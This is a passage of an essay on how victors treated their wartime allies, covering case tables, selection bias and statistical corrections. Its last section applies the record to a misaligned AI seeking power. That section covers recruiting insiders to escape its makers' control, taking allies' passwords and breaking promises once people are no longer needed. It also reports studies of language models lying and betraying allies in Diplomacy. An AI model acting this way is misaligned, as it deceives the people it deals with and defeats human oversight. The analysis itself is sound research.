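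In the reputation formula, the victor's aim determines g, the one-time gain from breaking the promise. Taking land makes g large. It also reduces v, the yearly value of other people's trust, because a settler state needs fewer allies as its own population grows. The aim is therefore part of the same calculation as the other factors, but an ally may find it easier to judge in advance. A chief in 1813 could see how many farmers were waiting on the Georgia side of the border, even though he had no way of knowing how long Jackson would need him.

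The effect of legal claims is harder to separate from that of the victor's other interests. Philip II had reasons to listen to Tlaxcala, since he wanted loyal towns that could hold back ambitious settlers and wanted his subjects to see him as a just king. Without those interests, the Tlaxcalan grants might have had as little effect as the Cherokee treaties. Jackson controlled the soldiers who could have kept settlers off Cherokee land, but he wanted the Cherokees gone.

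A document mainly protects allies when a new ruler inherits a promise he did not make. Philip had made no promise to Tlaxcala, and the men who had fought beside Cortés were mostly dead by 1562, but their descendants could still show him his father's seal and ask him to renew the grant. Tlaxcalans went on reminding the Crown of their services for more than two centuries, and the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of their privileges dated 1732 to 1808. Spanish rule ended in 1821, but the province resisted absorption into neighbouring Puebla, and it is now the smallest state in Mexico.

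## Selection and survivorship bias in counting the cases

Tlaxcala kept its royal grants for centuries, which is one reason historians know so much about how it fared. Most allies left far fewer records. A count of how often victors rewarded their allies therefore depends on which allies left records and who wrote about them, as well as on how victors behaved.

The table lists the 28 allies described above. The years run from the victory, or from the end of the war if the patron lost or left.

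| Ally | Patron and starting year | Factor | After 5 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadyrov family | Russia, 2000 | Arms: one commander, own territory | Rewarded | Not reached |
| Yamadayev brothers | Russia, 2000 | Arms: weaker than a fellow ally | Rewarded | Not reached |
| Village Guards | Turkey, 1999 | Arms: on the state's payroll | Rewarded | Not reached |
| Sons of Iraq | Iraq, 2008 | Arms: many men, no common command | Discarded | Not reached |
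| Edwin and Morcar | William I, 1066 | Arms: a threat to the king | Discarded | Discarded |
| Waltheof | William I, 1066 | Arms: safe until the north was quiet | Rewarded | Discarded |
| Wu Sangui | Qing, 1644 | Arms: able to march on the capital | Rewarded | Discarded |
| Harkis | France, 1962 | Arms: disarmed first | Discarded | Discarded |
| Buganda's chiefs | Britain, 1900 | Usefulness: ran a government | Rewarded | Rewarded |
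| Kakungulu | Britain, 1901 | Usefulness: conquest finished | Mixed | Unclear |
| Ilchinhoe | Japan, 1910 | Usefulness: Japan had its own officials | Discarded | Discarded |
| Korean aristocrats | Japan, 1910 | Usefulness: treaty already signed | Rewarded | Mixed |
| Chiricahua scouts | United States, 1886 | Usefulness: task finished | Discarded | Discarded |
| Western Apache scouts | United States, 1886 | Usefulness: still some work | Rewarded | Mixed |
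| Rhodes | Rome, 188 BC | Rivals: Macedon fell in 168 BC | Rewarded | Discarded |
| Pergamon | Rome, 188 BC | Rivals: Macedon fell in 168 BC | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Omichund | East India Company, 1757 | Rivals: other go-betweens | Discarded | Discarded |
| Mir Jafar | East India Company, 1757 | Rivals: a son-in-law to replace him | Discarded | Mixed |
| Jagat Seths | East India Company, 1757 | Rivals: no other bank as large | Rewarded | Mixed |
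| Syrian Democratic Forces | United States, 2019 | Rivals: a substitute after 2024 | Mixed | Not reached |
| White Loyalists | Britain, 1783 | Reputation | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Six Nations on the Grand River | Britain, 1783 | Reputation | Mixed | Mixed |
| Western nations | Britain, 1783 | Reputation | Discarded | Discarded |
| Afghan employees | United States, 2021 | Reputation | Mixed | Not reached |
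| Friendly Creeks | United States, 1814 | Aim: land | Discarded | Discarded |
| Cherokees | United States, 1814 | Aim: land | Mixed | Discarded |
| Tlaxcala | Spain, 1521 | Aim: tribute, with a king to petition | Mixed | Mixed |
| Huejotzingo | Spain, 1521 | Aim: tribute, with a king to petition | Discarded | Discarded |

After five years, 12 of the 28 cases count as rewarded, 10 as discarded and 6 as mixed. Only 21 have a fifty-year score, because six of the starting dates are too recent and the later fate of Kakungulu's estate is unclear. Of those 21, 3 count as rewarded, 12 as discarded and 6 as mixed. Nine of the 21 had counted as rewarded after five years, and of these, three kept their reward, three kept part of it, and three lost it.

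Many of these scores are judgement calls. Huejotzingo kept its land and its council, so another historian might call it mixed. Counting the mixed cases as rewarded would raise the rewarded share at fifty years from 14% to 43%. The list omits Kurdish Hezbollah, which had no known promise from Turkey, and allies mentioned only for comparison, such as the Maasai.

Each case was chosen because it illustrates a factor or shows one failing to predict the outcome, and the choice also favored cases that made a good contrast. The cases are therefore not a representative sample, and they can't be used to estimate how often victors reward their allies (12 out of 28 here) or how often the reward lasts (3 out of 21).

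Three cases fit none of the five factors well: the Korean aristocrats, whose rewards cost little; the Yamadayevs, whom a fellow ally destroyed; and the white Loyalists, who had access to Parliament.

Adding a factor for each of these three would make the explanation fit better without making it more likely to be true. Five factors, each present or absent, already allow 32 combinations, more than the number of cases.

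### Who leaves a record

Allies who died tend to drop out of the record, which makes collaboration look safer than it was. Estimates of the harkis killed after the ceasefire differ by a factor of fifteen, largely because nobody kept lists of them. In Iraq, according to the Washington Institute's *Militias in Iraq's Security Forces*, Islamic State killed members of the Sons of Iraq one by one after 2011. Interviewers can ask only the survivors what the Americans had promised them.

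Even a town that survived can be almost absent from the historical record. Huaquechula, south-west of Puebla, also fought for the Spaniards, but few of its early colonial papers survive, and almost all of them are in Spanish rather than Nahuatl. Historians did not work out until the early 2000s that a painted cloth from the town shows its warriors helping to conquer Guatemala.

Petitions bias the count in the opposite direction, because contented allies seldom had reason to write to a king. Huejotzingo's council wrote to Philip II in 1560 after its tribute had risen about sevenfold. If the tribute had stayed at 2,050 pesos, the council might not have written, and the town might now look like a loyal ally about which little is known. Tlaxcala is a partial exception, since it was a favoured ally but still had to write to defend its privileges.

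Petitions also depend on there being someone to receive them. The Loyalists left thousands of claims because Parliament set up a commission to hear them, while the complaints of the Native nations survive mostly where a British officer wrote them down. The written record therefore over-represents victors with courts and clerks. Such victors may well have treated allies better than victors who kept no files, in which case petitions make individual victors look worse than they were and victors in general look better.

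Retelling adds another bias, because a betrayal makes a better story than a pension paid on time. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the Spanish conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world. His summary of Mexico ends with the Spaniards violating signed treaties and betraying their native allies. He later added a note to the copy on the forum LessWrong, saying that he was not sure this was true and that it "may have been fake news". The version on the AI Impacts site still includes the claim without the note.

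An account can overemphasize betrayal even when every statement in it is accurate. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, describes in its main text how Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans and drove tribes off their land. Its footnotes add that some European factions mostly kept their deals and that many rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters, so a reader who skips the footnotes will remember only the betrayals.

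Some writers make the opposite mistake and assume that an ally enjoyed a privilege because it was granted on paper. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* lists tribute exemptions among the things Tlaxcala won by its alliance, along with better jobs, the right to bear arms and permission to keep its original names. But Spanish officials seem never to have respected the general tribute exemption of 1585.

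### Allies missing from every list

A count of how victors treated their allies leaves out everybody who backed the side that lost. In the 1630s and 1640s, the Dutch and the Portuguese fought over north-eastern Brazil, and the Potiguara people split between them. Felipe Camarão fought for the Portuguese, who won. The king gave him a title and a knighthood, and Brazil still honours him as a national hero. His kinsman Pedro Poti fought for the Dutch. The Portuguese captured him in 1649, and he died in their custody. Poti is much less well known, and a list of the victors' allies would not include him.

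Leaving out people like Poti makes collaboration look more likely to be rewarded than it was when the ally had to choose. Maren's invader had a 60% chance of winning with the town's help. If he had a 50% chance of rewarding the town after a victory, and could give it nothing after a defeat, the town's chance of a reward when it sent the archers was 30%.

Five of the 28 allies in the table backed a power that lost or left, but those powers were France, Britain and the United States, which all survived defeat with their treasuries and archives intact. A defeated pretender or rebel army could seldom pay anyone or keep records. All four cases about reputation also involve patrons who lost, so the table contains no direct evidence on whether concern for reputation restrained powers that won.

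Kokotajlo, who was interested in the conquerors rather than their allies, denied that he had picked only successes. He argued that three huge conquests from one small region could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. One of those failures was Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition, which landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Anyone there who had hoped to use the Spaniards against a neighbour would have gained nothing and left no trace in the record.

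People with little to offer may never have received a promise. Britain did not offer the villages east of Buganda, which had no central ruler, anything like the 1900 Agreement. Lists of collaborators therefore contain an unusual number of strong, well-organised groups, which were probably treated better on average than a weak group should expect. The lists also make it harder to see how much strength matters, because the weakest groups are missing.

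The count also leaves out some strong potential allies because they refused to collaborate. In the original example, Maren kept its archers at home because it foresaw that the invader would cheat. If most potential allies were that careful, the alliances that did form would mostly involve either victors with some reason to keep their word or allies who were desperate or mistaken. Nobody knows how many alliances were of each kind.

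### Choosing cases by how they ended

A study of only the betrayed collaborators cannot separate the causes of betrayal from what all collaborators have in common. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives a well-known example. Many scholars had tried to explain fast economic growth by studying only Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over unions, so the scholars concluded that controlling workers helped growth.

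Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for how severely they repressed labour and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, the score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, where slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones, it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative.

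A list of betrayed collaborators cannot show whether a large difference in strength made betrayal more likely, though it may have. The Creeks, the Ilchinhoe, Omichund and the Chiricahua scouts all helped a much stronger power and were betrayed, but Pergamon, Buganda's chiefs and the Loyalists also depended on a much stronger power and did well.

Choosing cases by place can have the same effect. Geddes points out that choosing East Asian countries amounts to choosing fast growers, because growth averaged 5.2% a year in East Asia and 1.0% in Africa over the period. A historian who took every case from the American frontier would find mostly discarded allies, whatever his question.

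Geddes instead chose cases by the supposed cause, to test Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military pressure helped to set off the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. She took nine Latin American countries that met the other conditions Skocpol thought necessary, and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had brought invasion or cost territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution, two revolutions with no such defeat, and one revolution, in Bolivia, that followed a defeat as the theory predicts. Geddes admits that her measure of pressure was crude and that she did not choose the countries at random, so she treats the result as grounds for doubting the theory rather than a refutation.

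The year a study ends can also determine its conclusion. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years in which prices rose by 5% and 10%, and suggested that competing groups had learned to stop pushing prices up. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had.

Some of the scores above depend just as much on when the case is scored. In 2005 the Yamadayevs still commanded their men, but by 2009 Ramzan Kadyrov had destroyed their power. The Syrian Democratic Forces still governed north-eastern Syria in March 2024, five years after the last Islamic State territory fell, but less than two years later they lost most of it in a day.

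Geddes still thinks that studies of a few chosen cases are ideal for working out how something happened and suggesting causes, although they cannot test those causes. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the same problem, warns of "complexification based on extreme cases". A researcher who looks only at extreme outcomes may find that the usual causes explain little of the difference between them, and so keep adding special ones.

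Paired comparisons do not remove selection bias if the researcher already knows both outcomes. Gisselquist observes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and building the pairs afterwards. Anyone who compares Rhodes with Pergamon has probably done the same, since both are familiar because of how Rome treated them. The comparison can still show that Rome punished one ally more than another after Macedon fell, but it provides little evidence of how often such unequal treatment occurred.

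### Correcting for uneven records

The effect of uneven recording is easy to calculate if the rates are known. Let r be the true share of allies who were rewarded, a the chance that a rewarded ally appears in the record, and b the chance that a discarded one does. Then the rewarded share of the recorded cases is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose conquerors rewarded 100 of their 200 allies and discarded the rest, and historians know of 80% of the rewarded but only 40% of the discarded. The record would then contain 80 rewarded and 40 discarded allies, so 67% of the recorded allies were rewarded. If the two rates were swapped, the figure would be 33%, even though the conquerors still rewarded half of their allies.

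The correction is simplest with odds, meaning the number of rewarded allies for each discarded one. The true odds are the recorded odds multiplied by b/a. In the first example, the recorded odds are 2 and b/a is one half, so the true odds are 1, which matches our starting assumption that half the allies were rewarded.

Excluding mixed cases, the table has 12 allies who were rewarded and 10 who were discarded after five years, so 55% were rewarded. The corrected share is 38% if rewarded allies were twice as likely as discarded ones to end up in the table, and 71% if discarded allies were twice as likely as rewarded ones. With recording rates this uncertain, the five-year count can't show whether most allies were rewarded.

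The fifty-year count of 3 rewarded and 12 discarded is harder to overturn. For the true share rewarded to be half, discarded allies would have to be four times as likely as rewarded ones to appear in the sample. A bias that strong is possible, because people like stories of betrayal and many of these cases came from a search for contrasts.

An ally's case also has to pass several stages to reach such a table. Someone must write it down, later writers must repeat it, and an author must choose it, so its chance of appearing is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose records survive for 80% of rewarded allies and 40% of discarded allies, but writers retell 10% of the surviving rewards and 30% of the surviving betrayals. Then 8% of rewarded allies and 12% of discarded allies reach the retold cases. If half of all allies were rewarded, 40% of the retold cases would be rewards. The bias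 from retelling more than cancels the bias from survival, and nobody could tell this from the final list.

When cases are recorded unevenly, comparisons between groups of allies, such as those who could appeal to a distant king and those who could not, can be more reliable than overall percentages. Epidemiologists rely on this when they compare patients with healthy people in studies that include far more patients than a random sample would.

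| | Rewarded | Discarded | Share rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allies who could appeal | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All allies who could not | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Recorded allies who could appeal | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Recorded allies who could not | 32 | 24 | 57% |

The recorded rows again assume that 80% of rewarded allies and 40% of discarded ones entered the record. This makes the reward rate too high both for allies who could appeal and for those who could not, but the odds of a reward are still 2.25 times as great for those who could, as in the full population. A biased archive can therefore still show correctly that appeals helped.

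This works only if the chance of being recorded depends on the outcome but not on the factor. Appeals violate that condition, because a court creates records of the people who complain to it. If 80% of the discarded allies who could appeal left a record, instead of 40%, the archive would contain 48 rewarded and 32 discarded allies who could appeal. Their share rewarded would be 60%, against 57% for those who could not, so a court that had made a large difference would appear to have had almost no effect. Huejotzingo's grievance, for example, survives in a letter partly because the town had a king to write to.

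### How little a small count can show

Suppose a historian avoided every bias, drew 15 allies at random and found that victors had rewarded 6 of them. The share in the sample is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 68%. Over many repeated samples, ranges calculated this way contain the true share at least 95% of the time. The 15 cases are therefore compatible with victors rewarding anywhere from one ally in six to two in three.

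The same calculation gives a range of 24% to 63% for the 12 of 28 at five years and 3% to 36% for the 3 of 21 at fifty years. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the cases as random, independent draws and so allow only for chance. Adding more cases from the same slanted archives would narrow the ranges further without reducing the biases above.

The 28 rows are not independent cases. Half of them have Britain, its East India Company or the United States as patron. Omichund, Mir Jafar and the Jagat Seths all took part in one plot, and the Kadyrovs grew stronger by destroying the Yamadayevs. Conquerors also copy one another. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro learned from Cortés, since their strategies were so similar. Cortés is also the main example in *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, so that essay does not add a second case.

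As a rough rule, n cases in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. If the 15 allies came from three victors, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 7 independent cases. Three rewards out of 7 gives a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 82% for the reward rate, which excludes very little.

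Excluding the eight rows for Britain and its company hardly changes the share of allies rewarded after five years, which becomes 9 of 20. At fifty years, only 1 of the remaining 14 allies, Pergamon, counts as rewarded. The other two lasting rewards came from Britain, and both went to allies with land grants or compensation settled in law. Such settlements may have made rewards more durable, or Britain's empire may just have lasted long enough to honour them.

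### Which cases count as comparable

Even with a perfect dataset, an ally would have to decide which cases to compare itself with, because any case belongs to many groups, and each can have a different base rate. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

Someone in 2019 could have used three comparisons to guess how the Syrian Democratic Forces would fare over the next five years. They were an American ally, and the United States had rewarded one of the five earlier American allies in the table, if the Sons of Iraq count as one. They had their own army, and five of the eight allies in the rows on arms did well. They were also a militia on the winning side of a war, and governments had taken 24 of the 132 militias in Bolte and colleagues' data into their security forces. These comparisons suggest chances of 20%, 63% and 18%, and none is plainly the wrong one to use.

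Narrowing the comparison group makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. Only one militia fits the description of belonging to an ethnic minority, holding territory, guarding foreign prisoners and having a hostile neighbour. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. His advice is hard to follow for most collaborators before the twentieth century, because no group has such statistics.

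It would be better to choose several groups before looking at the percentages, and to report the range. An author who has seen the percentages can nearly always find a group that supports the conclusion he prefers. For example, the share of collaborators who were rewarded is higher among "chiefs who collected taxes for Britain" than among "people who helped settlers."

### Testing an encyclopaedia for missing kingdoms

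Using data from John Stewart's encyclopaedia of African states and rulers, Müller-Crepon found that royal lines survived more often under British than under French rule. If Stewart had recorded kingdoms more fully in one empire than in the other, his uneven coverage could have produced the difference. Müller-Crepon checked the encyclopaedia before relying on it, which few studies of conquest do with their sources.

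Müller-Crepon tested this in three ways. He first measured the length in characters of Stewart's historical account of each state, reasoning that a source that favoured British territory would probably describe the states there in more detail. With all his controls included, the difference in length between the two empires could easily have been due to chance.

He then measured places instead of states, which is the more useful check because a kingdom missing from the list has no entry to measure. For each of 893 ethnic settlement areas mapped by the anthropologist George Murdock, he counted the years before 1885 in which the area had contained a state that Stewart listed. Finally, he replaced the ethnic areas with 9,692 equal-sized grid squares. British areas did not have significantly more recorded history on any of these measures.

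Societies with a highly centralised government had about 85 more years of recorded statehood than those with no central ruler. Müller-Crepon takes this as a sign that the encyclopaedia is accurate, since it agrees with Murdock's separate coding of which societies had states. That is reasonable, but the pattern also means that small chiefdoms are probably missing under both empires, so the results apply best to larger kingdoms.

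The first test used about 100 states, and within its margin of error, British entries could be anywhere from 23% shorter to 79% longer than French ones. None of the three tests can show whether Stewart missed kingdoms that collapsed soon after conquest. If he missed them equally often in both empires, both survival rates are too high, but the comparison between them may still be sound. A fourth check could compare the encyclopaedia with treaties and military reports from the years of conquest, which name rulers before anyone knew whether they would last.

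He also reran his analysis with each colony weighted equally, and again with each colony left out in turn, and found that the result depends partly on Nigeria.

### How to build a better dataset

A useful dataset would begin with a list of potential allies drawn up without regard to how they fared. Central Mexico would be a good starting point, because Spanish tribute registers list towns whether or not they ever complained. For every town that existed in a region in 1519, researchers would record whether it helped Cortés, resisted him, stayed out of the war or changed sides. The towns that helped nobody would provide the comparison that the table lacks. The list should also include the allies of failed conquerors and people who asked for an alliance and did not get one.

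One group of researchers would then score the factors, reading only documents written before the victory, so that knowing an ally lost would not lead them to score it as weak. A second group, without seeing those scores, would record what the victor had promised and what the ally received. Most existing data leave out the promise, which needs its own entry, with the wording and date where they survive and "unknown" where they do not. Dropping the unknowns would bring back the bias towards allies with good archives.

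Each score should cite its evidence. *The Pro-Government Militias Database (PGMD)* (Carey, Mitchell and Paula, 2022) links every militia to the main documents used to describe it, so others can check and dispute the coding. For collaborators, this would matter most in the mixed cases, where careful readers could easily disagree.

Studies should score outcomes every year, not only at five and fifty years. Müller-Crepon's data work this way, with 5,237 yearly observations from about 120 states. Recent cases can then be included for the years observed so far. The Kadyrovs would count as an alliance that has lasted 26 years and has not ended, and the Syrian Democratic Forces as one that lasted about seven years after victory. The scale also needs a category for allies whom victors neither rewarded nor discarded, such as militias that carry on after a war. *The Frontlines Have Shifted* (Shaw and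 Aliyev 2021) examines why such groups persist.

Researchers could estimate how many allies are missing by using a method that biologists developed for counting fish. They would compile two lists of allies from separate kinds of source, such as chronicles and tax rolls, and count the names on both. If one list has 40 rewarded allies, the other has 30, and 24 are on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. If the lists have 20 and 15 discarded allies, with 6 on both, the estimated total is also 50.

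Together the two lists would contain 46 rewarded allies and 29 discarded ones, so a simple count would find that 61% were rewarded. The overlaps between the lists give an estimate of 50%, as well as the recording rates that the correction formula needs. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an ally more likely to appear on the other. But famous allies tend to be on both, which would make the estimated totals too low, and an ally nobody wrote about could not be on either.

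## What the record says about an AI's promises to human allies

Researchers who study the dangers of AI worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such a system might one day want power that people would refuse to give it. At first it could not do everything alone, so it might ask people to rent computers, open a bank account, connect a machine or argue its case inside a government, and offer them money, safety or high office in return.

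An AI could pay for some human help immediately, and a person who rents out a server for cash does not have to trust the tenant. Promises matter when the AI offers something it doesn't have yet, as Maren's invader did when he offered a tax exemption in a kingdom he had not taken. A written contract would add little, because no court could enforce a bargain to overthrow its own government.

### Why an AI might break its word

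On If Anyone Builds It, the site that accompanies their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue against trusting such promises. They imagine an AI that people can still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse.

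Yudkowsky and Soares trace human honour to a shortcut in evolution. Keeping promises benefits people who will deal with each other again, but evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct limited to those cases. People therefore sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Developers shape an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its output, and the two writers doubt that this process would find the same shortcut. If developers trained an AI to keep deals, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to end up with a distorted version of that preference, as far from promise-keeping as a taste for ice cream is from having children.

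Self-interest would not make a superintelligence keep its promise, because nobody could punish it for cheating. Sincerity would not be enough either, because the AI that made the promise would be much weaker than the one that had to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare the stronger AI to an adult who does not feel bound by a promise made at the age of four. The successor problem would then arise even though nobody had died or lost office.

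Even if some AIs could bind their later selves, people would still have to tell them apart from AIs that were lying or mistaken about themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. If you can't tell the cars apart, buying is worthwhile only if you think the chance of getting a working one is above 80%. Sellers of broken cars will make the same claims as honest sellers, and an AI could likewise supply a convincing but useless test of its own honesty.

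Two AIs might be able to check each other's promises by reading each other's code. In 2014 MIRI published work on FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a game they play only once. People cannot read an AI's workings in this way, so a superintelligence could keep its bargains with other AIs while cheating people.

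Yudkowsky and Soares think the Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans saw themselves as playing the last round of a game, when the other side can no longer retaliate. In a note, they add the example of Mir Jafar, whom the East India Company made nawab of Bengal before becoming the province's real ruler. They think that when victors did keep their deals, it was partly because people vary in their sense of honour.

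The East India Company put Mir Jafar on the throne as promised, then removed him three years later when a relative seemed better able to pay. The fact that the Company had a substitute explains his fall at least as well as a lack of honour does. It can also be hard for a power to know when it will no longer need an ally. Britain abandoned the western Native nations in 1783 and needed their warriors again in 1812.

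What we should expect from an AI depends on why the victors kept their promises. If they acted mainly out of honour, an AI without honour should keep fewer promises than they did. If they mostly served their own interests, an AI in a similar position might keep its promises too, but that reason would last only while it needed something from people. The record gives more support to self-interest. Britain rewarded Buganda's chiefs while they collected its taxes, and Turkey kept paying the Village Guards partly because the PKK might return. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Britain's compensation of white Loyalists, since it had little more to gain from most of them. Conscience probably played a part there, alongside kinship and lobbying.

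### Reasons to expect better treatment

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why Native Americans still have some land and rights when the United States could take them. Enough other Americans came to think that taking everything would be wrong. Native Americans could also do enough damage in a last fight to make the remaining land not worth taking. Other minorities would see an attack on Native rights as a threat to their own and oppose it.

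According to the post, these reasons probably wouldn't protect people from misaligned AIs. Such AIs might not mind killing, and people would be less able to do damage as AIs took over the economy and perhaps the armed forces. The third reason could still apply if many AIs with different values found it useful to keep a common system of law. People might then live as many Native Americans do now, poor and with little influence but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2020 essay on Cortés, put the chance of something like this working at about 5%.

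Much depends on how many kinds of AI there are. Kokotajlo expected perhaps three to ten companies to train the most powerful systems, and all copies of one company's system might share the same values. A few such factions could make treaties with one another, as countries do, without needing laws that protect minorities. In the coalition model, the player with power 4 was safe because the player with power 7 needed its help against the player with power 10. If people added nothing to any faction's strength, no faction would have that reason to protect them.

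These reasons also concern people in general, while an ally wants to know whether it would get anything extra for helping. A Native nation's rights today do not depend on which side its ancestors took in 1814, and those rights became more secure only after the United States had taken most of the land.

Another reason for hope is that conquerors continued to need local elites. The Spaniards in Mexico and the British in Buganda could not have governed without them. An AI might likewise need people to run power stations, maintain machinery and persuade others to accept its rule, which would give it a practical reason to keep its allies content. That reason would last only as long as using people takes fewer resources than the alternatives.

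An AI might also keep its promises because doing so would cost it little. If it promised 1,000 helpers $10 million a year each, the total of $10 billion would be less than 0.01% of what the world economy now produces in a year, and an AI that controlled the world might produce far more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would not give up even a small quantity of resources to keep its word when it could lie instead.

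Victors have often withheld rewards they could easily have given. The United States could have spared Kayitah and Martine, the two scouts who persuaded Geronimo to surrender, with little effort, but the army deported them with the people they had brought in. Japan gave Korean aristocrats titles, which were also easy to grant, because it wanted their consent to look genuine. The ease of giving a reward matters only if the victor has some reason to give it. Even a slight wish to keep its word could be enough for a very rich AI to reward its human allies, so the disagreement is about whether it would have any such wish.

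Astral Codex Ten describes a proposed amnesty in which a company or government would reward any misaligned AI that admitted it. Kokotajlo worried less about whether the AIs would accept than about whether people would keep the promise, since AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might demand that the government shut the AI down. But people could write such an offer into law, which an AI planning to seize power could not do for its human allies.

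### Where an AI would fall on each factor

An AI that runs on computers in other people's buildings is vulnerable to anyone who can cut the power, so its human allies are strongest at the start. They lose that strength once the AI controls its own machines and can defend them. Until then it would have good reason to keep every promise, so the allies could learn little from its early good behaviour. It might also ask them to hand over passwords or control of equipment, which would disarm them. Ramzan Kadyrov is safe partly because Moscow would find it hard to remove him from Chechnya. People probably couldn't hold any place in the same way against a system more capable than all of them.

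Human allies might not stay useful for long either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Armed groups in eastern Congo took several years to learn the village chiefs' work, and Buganda's chiefs stayed useful for a generation. An AI that improves this quickly might need its human helpers for less time than it took to recruit them.

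The index covers only work that people can do on a computer, and the best model failed on more than half of the projects. It does not measure whether an AI can repair a transformer, carry a crate or sign a document that only an official may sign. People would keep their value longest in such jobs. But an official's signature may be useful only once. Yi Wan-yong's was, and Japan kept rewarding him mainly for the appearance of consent. An AI that no longer cared what people thought would not have that reason to reward its collaborators.

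An AI's human allies would be safer while rival AIs and governments could still win, because an ally whom the AI cheated could take their knowledge and access to the other side. If a single AI defeated every rival, its allies would lose this protection, as Rhodes did when Macedon fell. The AI could also choose among billions of people for most kinds of help, so it could replace an ally who asked for too much with someone who asked for less.

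Omichund may be the closest match for a company insider who secretly helps an AI escape its makers' control. Clive needed him to stay quiet about the plot only until the battle, and an AI would likewise need its accomplice's silence only until it took power.

Reputation could still protect human allies if other AIs could see how the first AI treated them and cared about it. An AI that controlled the records could hide much of its conduct. Other AIs would care only if they took its treatment of people as a sign of how it would treat AIs like them. Merchants in Bengal could decide that Clive's trick on a blackmailer did not concern them, and AIs could decide the same about a broken promise to humans. AIs that could read one another's code, like FairBot, would have even less use for a record of past conduct, since they could check each other directly.

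If other AIs did care how an AI treated people, a long life would make it more trustworthy than a king. Under the reputation formula, a king with a discount factor, d, of 0.95 will give up a one-time gain of 10 only if his good name is worth at least about 0.53 a year. An AI that expected to last for thousands of years might have a d of 0.999, and it would give up the same gain if its good name were worth only 0.01 a year. But if nobody whose help it wanted cared how it treated people, its good name would be worth nothing, however patient it was.

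The AI's aims could matter more than any of this, and they are the hardest factor to judge in advance. An AI that wanted energy, metals and land would resemble the settlers in Georgia, who gained most if the Creeks left. An AI that wanted people to keep working, or liked having them around, would be closer to the Spaniards who lived on Mexican tribute. In either case, its allies might fare no better than anyone else. The defeated Aztecs of the capital kept their own council just as Spain's ally Huejotzingo did, and the Red Sticks and the friendly Creeks both ended up in the West. The AI's allies would also have no higher authority to petition, as Spain's allies had in their king, because an AI that had defeated every government would have no superior.

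### Language models that make and break alliances

Present-day AI systems cannot take over a country, but researchers have watched them make and break alliances in games. In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers fight over 1901 Europe. Players negotiate, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and no rule binds them to their agreements. The media company Every launched a version for AI models in June 2025. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the most successful models lied to and betrayed other players, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy* describes how an OpenAI model, o3, persuaded Claude to leave its ally with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won.

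Single games show little about how often such things happen. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) counted the promises that four models made while playing France and checked them against the orders that followed. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler conquest game based on *Risk*, with some human players. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned nine models a public promise in a one-round game and let them choose in private whether to keep it. *When Agents Lie* (2026), by the same group, let three models write their own announcements over ten rounds. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and colleagues, 2026), one agent agreed to supply another with catering, and both then had to carry out the deal over several weeks of changing prices and spoiled stock.

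| Experiment | Kind of promise | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Diplomacy, France only | 35.2% to 51.2%, depending on the model |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Deals in a conquest game | 29.8% by AI players, 34.6% by people |
| Shi and colleagues, one round | Promise assigned by the researchers | 56.6% on average |
| Shi and colleagues, ten rounds | Announcement by the model | 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and game |
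| Sajja and colleagues | Supply contract with a cooperative partner | Breach in 16% to 90% of runs |

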